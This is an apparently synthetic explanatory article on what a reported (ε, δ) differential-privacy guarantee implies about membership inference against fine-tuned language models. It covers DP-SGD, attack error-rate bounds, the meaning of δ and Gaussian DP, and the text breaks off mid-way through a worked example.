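# What a reported epsilon guarantees about membership leakage in fine-tuned models

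## Private fine-tuning and the membership attack it is meant to limit

Differentially private fine-tuning adapts a language model to sensitive text while limiting how much the finished model can reveal about any single record. Developers usually summarize the protection in one line, such as "fine-tuned with ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵". *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports those values for a copy of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, fine-tuned on 300 records. This style of reporting dates back to at least 2021, when *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, by Yu, Naik and colleagues, gave ε = 6.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for GPT-2 models of four sizes.

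A reported ε is hard for the people in the data to interpret. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) fine-tuned a medical chatbot on conversations between doctors and patients and reported versions at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 7, all with δ = 10⁻⁵. If the ε = 7 version were public, one of those patients might want to know whether a stranger with a copy of the model could find out that their conversation was in the training data. Epsilon bears on that question indirectly. The developer adds noise during training, a calculation turns the amount of noise into ε, and the code may or may not match the calculation. Membership attacks test the trained model directly, by trying to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

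### Fine-tuning and memorisation

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the training text becomes more probable. The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a predictable passage has a low loss. Pre-training adjusts the weights on a huge and largely public body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights with a much smaller dataset, often a proprietary one. Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024), in *SoK*, describe such datasets as especially likely to contain personal information.

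Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained model.

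Models tend to memorise small private datasets because they have many adjustable weights for each record and training usually passes over the data several times. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, measured the effect in models trained without differential privacy. After full fine-tuning of GPT-2 on news text, their attack, EZ-MIA, correctly flagged 82.6% of the training passages while wrongly flagging 1% of comparable passages that were not in the training data. With LoRA, it flagged 1.5% of the training passages, hardly better than guessing. For the much larger Llama-2-7B, it flagged 99.0% after full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA. With a bigger version of GPT-2, the attack already flagged 54.1% of training passages after one pass over the data, and 90.2% after three.

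LoRA lowers leakage in these tests, but the comparison covers only one configuration (rank 16). LoRA also doesn't limit how much one record can affect the weights, so it doesn't guarantee protection against leakage.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) uses a stricter definition of "memorised", counting a sequence only if it appears in the fine-tuning data and a prompt can draw it out of the model. By that standard, LoRA fine-tuning was highly resistant to memorisation. Membership is a less demanding test, because the attacker already has the text and only wants to know whether the developer trained on it.

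### The membership game

Revealing that single bit can still do harm. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record is in the dataset also learns that the person was infected.

Researchers define the attacker's task precisely as a game. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) includes a version that isolates one person's record by keeping it fixed across many rounds. In each round, a challenger draws a fresh dataset from the population and flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the challenger trains a model on the dataset plus the record, and if it lands tails, on the dataset alone. The training uses fresh randomness each time. The attacker then receives the model and the record and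 guesses how the coin landed.

The risk that the game measures depends on what stays fixed. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) pick a new record each time, either from the training set or from the general population, which gives the average risk over everybody. This average can hide the higher risk to an outlier, such as a patient with a very rare combination of symptoms. At the other extreme, the attacker also chooses the rest of the dataset to make the record stand out as much as possible. Ye and colleagues note that this worst case most resembles differential privacy.

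An attacker can make two kinds of error, so measuring its success takes two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attacker correctly calls members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members. Suppose the game runs for eight rounds, four with the record in the training data and four without. The attacker scores each round's model, with a higher score meaning stronger evidence of membership. The models trained with the record score 9, 7, 4 and 2, and those trained without it score 6, 5, 3 and 1.

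| Attacker answers "member" when the score is | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| above 6 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| above 3 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| above 1 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The AUC is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR for every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Here the member has the higher score in 11 of the 16 possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Published tests mostly use one model and thousands of records, because training a new model for every round takes a lot of compute, but the arithmetic is the same.

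AUC is a poor measure of how dangerous a membership attack is. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares an attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. The paper therefore recommends reporting TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. On an image classifier, a simple attack with 60% accuracy had a TPR of zero at that FPR because it recognised non-members well but could not confidently identify any members.

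### Loss attacks and reference models

Yeom and colleagues proposed that simple attack. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker calls a record a member if its loss falls below some threshold. The attack works whenever a model overfits, that is, when its loss is clearly lower on training data than on new data. But a small gap between training and test loss does not prove that a model is private. Yeom and colleagues also built a tampered training algorithm whose models generalise almost as well as normal ones, yet allow an attacker to determine membership exactly.

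The loss attack makes errors on text because some passages are easy to predict and others hard, whether or not the model has trained on them. A doctor's stock greeting has a low loss under any competent model, while a patient's account of an odd symptom may keep a high loss even after three passes of training.

A reference model corrects for this by estimating how probable the text would be without training on it. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious reference is the pre-trained model it started from. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) divides the record's probability under the pre-trained model by its probability under the fine-tuned one, and calls the record a member if the ratio is small enough. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the greeting from 0.020 to 0.021 and that of the odd symptom from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. The ratios are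 about 0.95 and 0.1, so the symptom is the stronger evidence of membership, although its loss is still far higher. In tests by Ilić and colleagues on fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and news text, adding the pre-trained reference raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.961.

Attackers can also train their own reference models, known as shadow models. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the technique. The attacker trains models on data similar to the target's, knows which records went into each, and uses their outputs to train a classifier to tell members from non-members. Carlini and colleagues apply the idea to one record at a time. They train some shadow models with the record and some without, fit a normal distribution to the record's losses in each group, and check which distribution makes the target model's loss more likely. This is close to playing the membership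 game directly, but it requires training many models.

### What differential privacy requires

Differential privacy sets a limit on all such attacks at once, including those nobody has invented yet. The definition in Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, is that a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

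Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M is the entire training run, from dataset to final weights, and the probabilities come from the randomness in that run. D and D′ are neighbouring if they are identical except for one record that only one of them contains. Some definitions, including the one in Yeom and colleagues, replace a record instead of removing it. What counts as one record, the privacy unit, is a separate choice. S can be any set of trained models. If S is the set of all models that would lead a given attacker in the game to answer "member", the inequality limits how much more often the attacker gives that answer when the record is in the training data than when it isn't.

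Epsilon sets the multiplicative part of the limit, e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Delta is a small additive term, which Abadi and colleagues prefer to keep below 1 divided by the number of records. Because D and D′ can swap places, the limit applies in both directions.

The formula contains no term for the attacker's skill or prior knowledge. Abadi and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the training method, sees the final weights and may control all the other records in the dataset. The guarantee applies to the training procedure, so two runs of the same procedure have the same ε even if one produces a leakier model.

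### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to meet the definition is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training repeatedly computes the average gradient over a batch of records (the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way. One step of DP-SGD runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch by including each record independently with probability q, which is called Poisson sampling.
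2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8); a gradient shorter than 1 stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size.
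7. Move the weights a small distance against the result.

After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by a vector of length at most C, so noise proportional to C can mask the change. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that each record's gradient must be clipped before any averaging. Ordinary training often clips the average instead, which still lets one extreme gradient determine the direction of the whole step. With LoRA, only the small matrices A and B are trained, so only their gradients are clipped and noised. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not whatever the frozen weights retain from pre-training.

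A real run takes thousands of steps, and each one adds to the privacy loss. Software called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps and a chosen δ. The clipping length does not affect ε because the noise scales with it. The learning rate, the model and the text of the records do not enter the calculation either. For σ = 4, q = 0.01, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the accountant used by Abadi and colleagues returns ε ≈ 1.26.

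Developers commonly choose a target ε first, then solve for the σ that achieves it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Empirical Privacy Variance* with targets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which they describe as common choices.

### Upper bounds from proofs, lower bounds from attacks

The accountant's ε is a proven upper bound on what a training run leaks if it follows the analysed procedure, and the run may leak much less. For the same example of 10,000 steps, the best general-purpose theorem available before 2016 gives ε ≈ 9.34, while the newer accountant gives 1.26. The noise and training are identical, but the newer analysis is tighter. The bound does not apply if the developer's code departs from the analysed procedure.

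An attack gives a measured lower bound on the true ε. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that differential privacy caps the TPR at every FPR, so an attacker who reaches a certain TPR shows that the true ε must be at least large enough to allow it. The bound is only as good as the attack. On the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and news text described earlier, Ilić and colleagues got a TPR of 5.5% with the loss attack and 82.6% with EZ-MIA, both at an FPR of 1%. With only the loss attack's result, the model would have seemed fairly safe.

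Bhujel's chatbot shows that a failed attack can establish little about privacy. Six membership attacks on the private versions produced AUCs between 0.510 and 0.555, but the same attacks scored between 0.515 and 0.548 on a version fine-tuned without privacy protection. The low scores therefore do not show that private fine-tuning reduced leakage. The private version's advantage for the patient is the proved limit on leakage, which also holds against better attacks, provided the code matches the proof.

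*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines a privacy audit as a procedure that returns a lower bound on the privacy parameter, at a stated confidence level such as 95%, to compare with the claimed upper bound. If a developer reports ε = 8 and the audit returns 3 at the same δ, the true value could lie anywhere from 3 to 8. If the audit returns 10, the training did not satisfy the published guarantee, unless the audit is faulty or this is one of the 1 in 20 cases where a 95% bound can be wrong.

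## What an (ε, δ) guarantee says about membership guesses

The definition of differential privacy translates directly into limits on a membership attacker's error rates. Let D be the dataset with the record in question, D′ the same dataset without it, and S the set of trained models that lead the attacker to answer "member". The true positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and the false positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], so the definition becomes

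TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) uses this inequality to relate the success of attacks to ε. At ε = 1, an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members, plus δ, which is usually too small to matter here.

The inequality stops being informative when the FPR is high. At ε = 3, its right-hand side passes 100% once the FPR exceeds about 5%. A mirror-image limit covers that range. The attacker answers "non-member" with probability 1 − FPR when the record is absent and 1 − TPR when it is present. Applying the definition to those answers, with D and D′ swapped, gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, or

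1 − TPR ≥ e^−ε · (1 − δ − FPR).

The left-hand side is the share of members the attacker misses. At ε = 3 and an FPR of 10%, every attacker misses at least 4.5% of the members.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if both limits hold for every attack and every pair of neighbouring datasets. An (ε, δ) guarantee is therefore equivalent to these limits on the error rates of membership tests.

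### The largest gap and the largest AUC

Adding the two limits together gives a cap on TPR − FPR, which researchers call the membership advantage:

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues derived this version in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020). Yeom and colleagues had earlier proved a cap of e^ε − 1, which exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out once ε is above 0.69. Erlingsson and colleagues lowered the cap to 1 − e^−ε(1 − δ). At ε = 1 and δ near 0, Yeom's cap is 1.72, Erlingsson's is 0.63 and this version's is 0.46.

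With δ near 0, the largest possible AUC is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Under the two limits, the highest possible curve of TPR against FPR consists of two straight lines. The first rises from the origin with slope e^ε to the point where the FPR is 1/(1 + e^ε) and the TPR is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The second continues from there to the point where both rates are 100%. Random guessing gives the diagonal, which has an area of one half beneath it, and the triangle between the diagonal and the two lines has an area of half the largest gap between TPR and FPR. The largest AUC is the sum of these two areas.

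| ε | e^ε | Largest TPR at 1% FPR | Largest TPR − FPR | Largest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 0.050 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 0.462 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% | 0.905 | 0.953 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.9993 | 0.9997 |

With δ = 10⁻⁵, every figure in the table stays the same at this precision.

These caps are tight for δ = 0, because a simple program reaches them. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that reports whether a dataset contains a cancer record for a person called Jessie. It gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1 the answer is right 73.1% of the time. At ε = 8 it is wrong only about once in 3,000 answers, and the program still satisfies ε-differential privacy.

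### From error rates to belief

A patient worried about a stranger may care less about error rates than about how sure the stranger can become. That depends on what the stranger believed beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership after seeing the model equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more probable that model is with the record than without it. If δ = 0, that factor is at most e^ε. For a prior probability λ,

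largest posterior = 1 / (1 + e^−ε · (1 − λ)/λ).

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the same formula in terms of log-odds. The fair coin in the membership game sets a prior of 50%, but a stranger who knows only that one person in a hundred used a medical service might start from 1%.

| ε | From a prior of 50% | From a prior of 1% | From a prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
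| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% | 0.20% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 23% |

The 50% column matches the largest AUC because both equal e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The odds can also fall by no more than a factor of e^ε, so a stranger cannot become certain that someone was left out either. At ε = 1, a 50% belief can drop no lower than 26.9%.

The low-prior columns show that accusations of membership can be unreliable even when the gap between TPR and FPR is large. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are members, and an attacker reaches the cap for ε = 3 at an FPR of 1%. The attacker correctly names about 20 members and wrongly names 99 non-members, so only 17% of the accusations are right. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) derives a cap on this percentage for any prior and FPR, and argues that membership advantage can grossly overstate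 the threat because it ignores the prior.

When δ is above zero, a few improbable training outcomes can push belief past these limits. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on how often this can happen when a procedure adds Gaussian noise to a published statistic. In the paper's simulations, belief passed the limits several orders of magnitude less often than the bound allows.

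### What a large epsilon leaves open

At ε = 8, which developers of language models do report, the guarantee alone allows an attack that catches 99.97% of members while wrongly naming about 0.03% of non-members. A patient who knew only ε could not rule out that someone who already thought their membership fairly likely could become nearly certain of it. The guarantee still protects people whose membership nobody has reason to suspect, because a prior probability of one in a million can rise to only about 0.3%.

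A large ε doesn't show that such an attack exists, though. The pair (8, 10⁻⁵) is consistent with many procedures, including the cancer-record program and a long run of DP-SGD, and these can differ greatly in how much they reveal. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) give two caps on the TPR at an FPR of 10% for the published settings of an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. The cap calculated from its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 99.95%. The cap calculated directly from the noise and sampling, without first reducing them to one pair, is 61%. Both are correct for the same training run, but the first is much looser because the reported pair discards most of the information.

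Actual attacks can perform further below the cap. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier with ε = 10 and attacked it with a loss threshold. At an FPR of 5%, this basic attack identified 7.8% of members, although ε = 10 on its own would permit more than 99.99%.

### When a measured rate can be compared with epsilon

The limits hold for every dataset and every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. Ordinary records can be much safer than the worst case, and *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) attributes the looseness of the limits to using one ε to cover all pairs of neighbouring datasets. An attack that exceeds the limit for even one pair, by more than chance can explain, contradicts the claimed guarantee.

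The probabilities come only from the randomness of training, so there is no true positive rate for one finished model and one patient, only a right or wrong answer from the attacker. A strict test for one record therefore repeats the training many times. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) do this, using a random bit to decide whether to include the target record or replace it with a blank record whose gradient is always zero. They count the attacker's errors across the runs and compare the result with the claimed ε.

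In the more common test of one model on thousands of records, TPR and FPR are averages over records. These averages obey the same limit if an independent coin flip decided whether each record went into the training data. If the flips for all records but one are held fixed, the datasets with and without that record are neighbouring, so the chance of the answer "member" when the record is in is at most e^ε times the chance when it is out, plus δ. This holds for every outcome of the other flips, and those outcomes are just as likely whether the chosen record is in or out, so the inequality still holds after averaging over them and then over all the records. The same argument applies to the mirror-image limit. Humphries and colleagues prove the corresponding cap on the gap between TPR and FPR for members and non-members drawn independently from one population.

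That argument concerns expected rates, so a comparison based on a finite test needs a margin of error. The comparison also needs an ε for the right kind of neighbouring dataset. If the tester fixes the number of training records in advance, a record can be removed only by replacing it with another, so the relevant ε is the one for replacement. Annamalai and colleagues point out that a replacement is one deletion and one addition, so guarantees for replacement typically require about twice as much noise. An ε calculated for adding or removing a record can therefore understate the leakage that the guarantee allows in such a test.

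The attacker must also learn about membership only through the model. Erlingsson and colleagues imagine a test in which every training image starts with a black pixel and every other image starts with a white one. An attacker can separate the two groups perfectly without looking at the model. The same would happen if the training conversations all dated from one year and the non-member conversations from another. A model with ε = 0, which had learned nothing from its training data, would then seem to reveal every record's membership. Choosing the attack's cut-off after seeing which records were members violates this condition more subtly. Erlingsson and colleagues accept this in practice because their bounds on leakage are loose anyway, but they acknowledge that it makes the comparison with ε not fully rigorous.

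The limits also cover anything that people later compute from the weights without returning to the private data, such as a chatbot's replies, a compressed copy or a version fine-tuned further on public text, so a developer does not need a new ε for each of these uses. An attack on the replies is also an attack on the weights, with generating the replies as its first step, so the set S already accounts for it. Kairouz and colleagues prove that, in general, later processing can make membership harder to detect but cannot make it easier.

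### Facts that other people's data reveal

Suppose many patients told their doctors that a certain drug disturbed their sleep, and a chatbot learned the connection from those conversations. Someone who knows that a neighbour takes the drug could use the chatbot to infer that the neighbour probably sleeps badly. The inference would work just as well if the neighbour had never spoken to any of those doctors. Differential privacy does not prevent this inference at any ε that leaves the model useful.

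Kifer and colleagues make the same point with a cancer study that ran from 1952 to 1972 and linked smoking to the disease. Anyone who sees a young smoker today can infer a raised risk of lung cancer, which might lead to higher insurance premiums. But the study cannot have breached that smoker's privacy, because the smoker was born after it ended. Kifer and colleagues count an unwanted inference as a privacy breach only if including the person's own record caused it. On that view, the right comparison is between what an attacker would conclude from the actual output and what the attacker would have concluded if the data holder had first replaced that person's record.

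The distinction came up in a public dispute over the 2020 US census. A working paper had argued that the Census Bureau's differentially private method might not protect privacy, because people's names and addresses predicted their ethnicity about as accurately with the protected data as with the 2010 data. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the method was working as intended. The predictor had learned a pattern in the population, and a person who moved across the country could get a different prediction. The reply is right about what the method guarantees, but an accurate prediction can still harm someone. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) suggests that policymakers who worry about such inferences combine differential privacy with other technical protections or rules on data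 use.

Several people's records can also contain the same secret. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that protection weakens gradually as the group grows. If one record has a guarantee of ε (with δ = 0), k records together have a guarantee of kε. Three relatives who mention the same inherited illness would have a joint guarantee of 3 if each had a guarantee of 1. The largest possible AUC would rise from 0.731 for an attacker trying to tell whether one record is present to 0.953 for an attacker trying to tell whether all three are present or all three absent.

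### Dependent records

Statistical dependence between records also weakens the guarantee against membership guesses. Humphries and colleagues consider a city with several hospitals, where a developer trains a model on the patients of one hospital and the attacker doesn't know which. Non-members come from the other hospitals. The attacker may use the model to work out which hospital supplied the training data, and then check whether a given patient resembles that hospital's patients. Thousands of records together reveal the hospital, so limiting the influence of any single record does not prevent the inference. In the extreme case where all n training records are identical, the proof gives a factor of e^(nε) instead of e^ε, which is too large to be useful for any realistic dataset.

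They then tested how much dependence matters, using standard attacks that were not designed to exploit it. In one experiment, they used an algorithm to divide US census records into two clusters of similar people, trained a model with DP-SGD on 10,000 records from one cluster, and took the non-members from the other. For ε of 1 and above, the gap between TPR and FPR came close to its maximum of 1, although the cap for independent records at ε = 1 is 0.46. In another, they deleted the gender column, trained on women only, and tested against an equal mix of men and women. At ε = 0.01, where the cap is 0.005, the attack did about as well as against a model trained on balanced data with no privacy protection.

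Those splits were artificial, but ordinary data collection had a similar effect. The attacks did better when all the members came from one of four heart-disease datasets, each from a different institution, than when the researchers shuffled the four together. The effect was smaller for hospital records from one region of Texas. Two research groups had prepared separate datasets from the US census, and the differences between the datasets helped an attacker tell members from non-members. DP-SGD made little difference in that test.

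These gaps don't show that the training broke its guarantee, and Humphries and colleagues say explicitly that differential privacy is not at fault. Their measurements suggest that the attacks mostly detected whether someone belongs to the kind of population the model learned from. In the gender experiment, they also tested the models on new records with the same gender balance as the training data. Accuracy on those records was very close to accuracy on the members, especially at low ε, so an attack that relies on how well the model fits a record would tend to label them members too.

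Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, offer a general answer to the claim that differential privacy assumes independent records. In their example, a mother and son, Ada and Byron, both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron inherits his genes from Ada, so the survey result can reflect her health through both of their records. The parameter ε limits the effect of changing Ada's answer while leaving Byron's alone, and this limit requires no assumption about independence or what the attacker knows. Using ε to limit what the result reveals about Ada's health does require assuming that the records are independent or that the attacker already knows all the others. Tschantz and colleagues relate this to the difference between secrets about a person and secrets from a person. The guarantee covers only secrets from a person, meaning the data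 that person hands over.

*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) measures privacy by how much an attacker's beliefs can change. It finds that this measure equals ε when records are independent given what the attacker knows, and can be n times as large when all n records are perfectly correlated. The disagreement is about what a membership test should measure, not about this mathematics. If a patient wants to know whether agreeing to the use of one conversation adds to the risk, ε bounds the increase, even when other patients' conversations are similar. But the patient may learn very little from ε about whether a stranger could link them to the clinic.

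Some datasets include everyone in a group, so inferring that a person belongs to the group also reveals membership in the dataset. This happens if a clinic trains a model on the conversations of every patient it has ever treated. The patients were not selected at random, and there are no comparable patients outside the dataset. The guarantee still limits what each conversation adds to the evidence, but the limits on TPR, AUC and belief no longer apply to an attacker who can recognise the clinic's patients as a group.

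## What delta means and why epsilon alone cannot be compared

Delta barely affected the limits on membership guesses, because it added only 10⁻⁵ to the maximum true positive rate. But if δ is too large, the guarantee permits a procedure that publishes people's records outright. The choice of δ also changes the ε that a developer reports for the same training run.

### Delta as the chance of a published record

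Researchers often describe δ as the probability that the guarantee fails. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) calls it "the probability with which this guarantee may not hold". *We Need a Standard* (2025), an interview study with differential privacy experts, describes δ as a bound on the probability of privacy failure.

This reading fits some procedures exactly. Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, gives the example of a program that publishes a randomly chosen fraction δ of the records in full. Replacing one person's record changes the output only if the program picks that record, which happens with probability δ. The probability of any set of outputs therefore changes by at most δ, so the program satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy. Although its ε is zero, the strictest possible value, the program exposes the full record of everyone it picks.

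The example shows why δ should be well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. At δ = 1/n, the program publishes one record in every run. A variant publishes each record independently with probability δ, so it publishes nδ records on average. With 10,000 conversations and δ = 10⁻⁵, the variant exposes somebody in about one run in ten. With a million conversations, the same δ allows it to publish an average of ten conversations per run.

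Conventions for choosing δ vary widely. Many developers of language models use 10⁻⁵ whatever the size of the dataset. According to *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), machine learning typically uses 1/n or 1/(10n), where n is the number of records. Gomez and colleagues describe another common choice, 1/n^c for some c above 1. With c = 1.1, nδ is still 0.4 for 10,000 records and 0.25 for a million, which is not well below one. Others choose a far smaller δ, as is done in cryptography. The US Census Bureau used 10⁻¹⁰ to state the guarantee for its 2020 redistricting data (Terada, Ito and colleagues, *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, 2026), so nδ is about 0.03 for a population of about 330 million.

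### How protection weakens under Gaussian noise

DP-SGD has no rare event in which it prints a record. Gaussian noise can take any value, so any set of weights that training produces with a record could also have arisen without it. Some outcomes are much more probable in one case than in the other, and the privacy loss measures by how much. For a trained model y,

L(y) = ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] ),

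with probability densities in place of probabilities when the output is continuous. Someone who sees y should multiply the odds of membership by e^L. If δ = 0, L never exceeds ε. In Canonne's program, L is infinite whenever the record appears in the output. Under Gaussian noise, L can exceed any fixed number, but large values quickly become very improbable.

*How to DP-fy ML* calls these two kinds of failure "catastrophic" and "graceful", and notes that the Gaussian mechanism, which adds Gaussian noise to a computed result, does not fail catastrophically. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) makes the same distinction in terms of an attacker's belief in membership. With Gaussian noise, that belief can approach certainty but never reach it.

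The exact relation between δ and the privacy loss shows where the common reading goes wrong. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, give the smallest δ that is valid for a chosen ε as

δ(ε) = average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)).

The average runs over the outcomes of training with the record, for the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. An outcome with infinite loss counts in full, so in Canonne's program δ is the probability of failure. An outcome whose loss is only 0.1 above ε counts for less than a tenth of that. The chance that the loss exceeds ε is therefore at least δ and can be several times larger. Saeidian and colleagues call the common reading misleading for this reason. An (ε, δ) guarantee does limit the chance of a loss above 2ε, which is at most δ/(1 − e^−ε).

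A variant called probabilistic differential privacy defines δ as the chance that the loss exceeds ε, but later processing of the output can break its guarantee. Suppose a program gives output A, B or C with probabilities 1%, 50% and 49% if a record is present, and 0%, 25% and 75% if it is absent. If the limit is a factor of 2 (ε = ln 2), only A exceeds it, so the chance of exceeding it is 1%. Suppose someone then relabels both A and B as "yes". The probabilities of "yes" are 51% and 25%, a ratio of 2.04, so the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 51%. The standard δ stays at 1%, because 1% − 2 × 0% and 51% − 2 × 25% both equal 1%.

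### The privacy profile and the trade-off curve

The formula for δ(ε) gives a valid δ for every ε, so a single training run satisfies a range of guarantees, in which a larger ε comes with a smaller δ. Researchers call δ(ε) the privacy profile. A developer who reports ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is reporting one point on it.

The trade-off curve presents the same information in terms of attacks. For each false positive rate α, it gives f(α), the lowest share of members that any attacker can miss, so the highest possible true positive rate (TPR) is 1 − f(α). By the definition of differential privacy, each pair on the privacy profile sets only two straight-line limits on the TPR. The tightest limit across all pairs at each α determines the trade-off curve.

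Gaussian differential privacy describes an entire curve with one number, μ. Imagine that the attacker receives a single number instead of a model. If the record was absent from training, the number comes from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the record was present, it comes from the same distribution shifted up by μ. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if detecting a record from its output is at least as hard as telling these two cases apart. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal draw is below x, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. Then

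f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), and so TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ).

The privacy profile also has an exact formula, which Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use to convert between μ and the usual pair:

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

If the attacker's number is x, the privacy loss is μx − μ²/2, which exceeds ε when x is above ε/μ + μ/2. The first Φ in the formula is the probability that x is above this threshold if the record was present, and the second is the same probability if the record was absent. The formula comes from applying the definition of differential privacy to the set of outcomes with a loss above ε and solving for δ.

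This description is exact for the Gaussian mechanism when one record can shift the result by μ standard deviations of the noise. It is approximate for DP-SGD, where random sampling and many steps change the shape of the curve, but it can be very close. Gomez and colleagues found that μ = 1.57 describes the trade-off curve almost perfectly for the image classifier they analysed at ε = 8. At an FPR of 10%, the formula gives Φ(−1.28 + 1.57), or 61%, which matches the cap they calculated directly from the noise and sampling.

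An (ε, δ) pair cannot be converted to μ unless the kind of procedure is known. Gomez and colleagues prove that for every ε and every positive δ, some procedure satisfies the pair but has no finite μ. Canonne's program is an example, because an attacker who answers "member" only when the record is printed identifies a share δ of members with no false positives, whereas every Gaussian curve has a TPR of zero at an FPR of zero. Terada and colleagues point out that when a developer reports only a pair, readers therefore cannot tell whether the training rules out catastrophic failure.

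### A worked example with μ = 1

Take a procedure whose trade-off curve is exactly Gaussian with μ = 1. To find its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, try values of ε in the formula until the result is 10⁻⁵. At ε = 4.38,

δ = Φ(0.5 − 4.38) − e^4.38 · Φ(−0.5 − 4.38)
= Φ(−3.88) − 79.8 · Φ(−4.88)
≈ 0.0000522 − 0.0000423
≈ 10⁻⁵.

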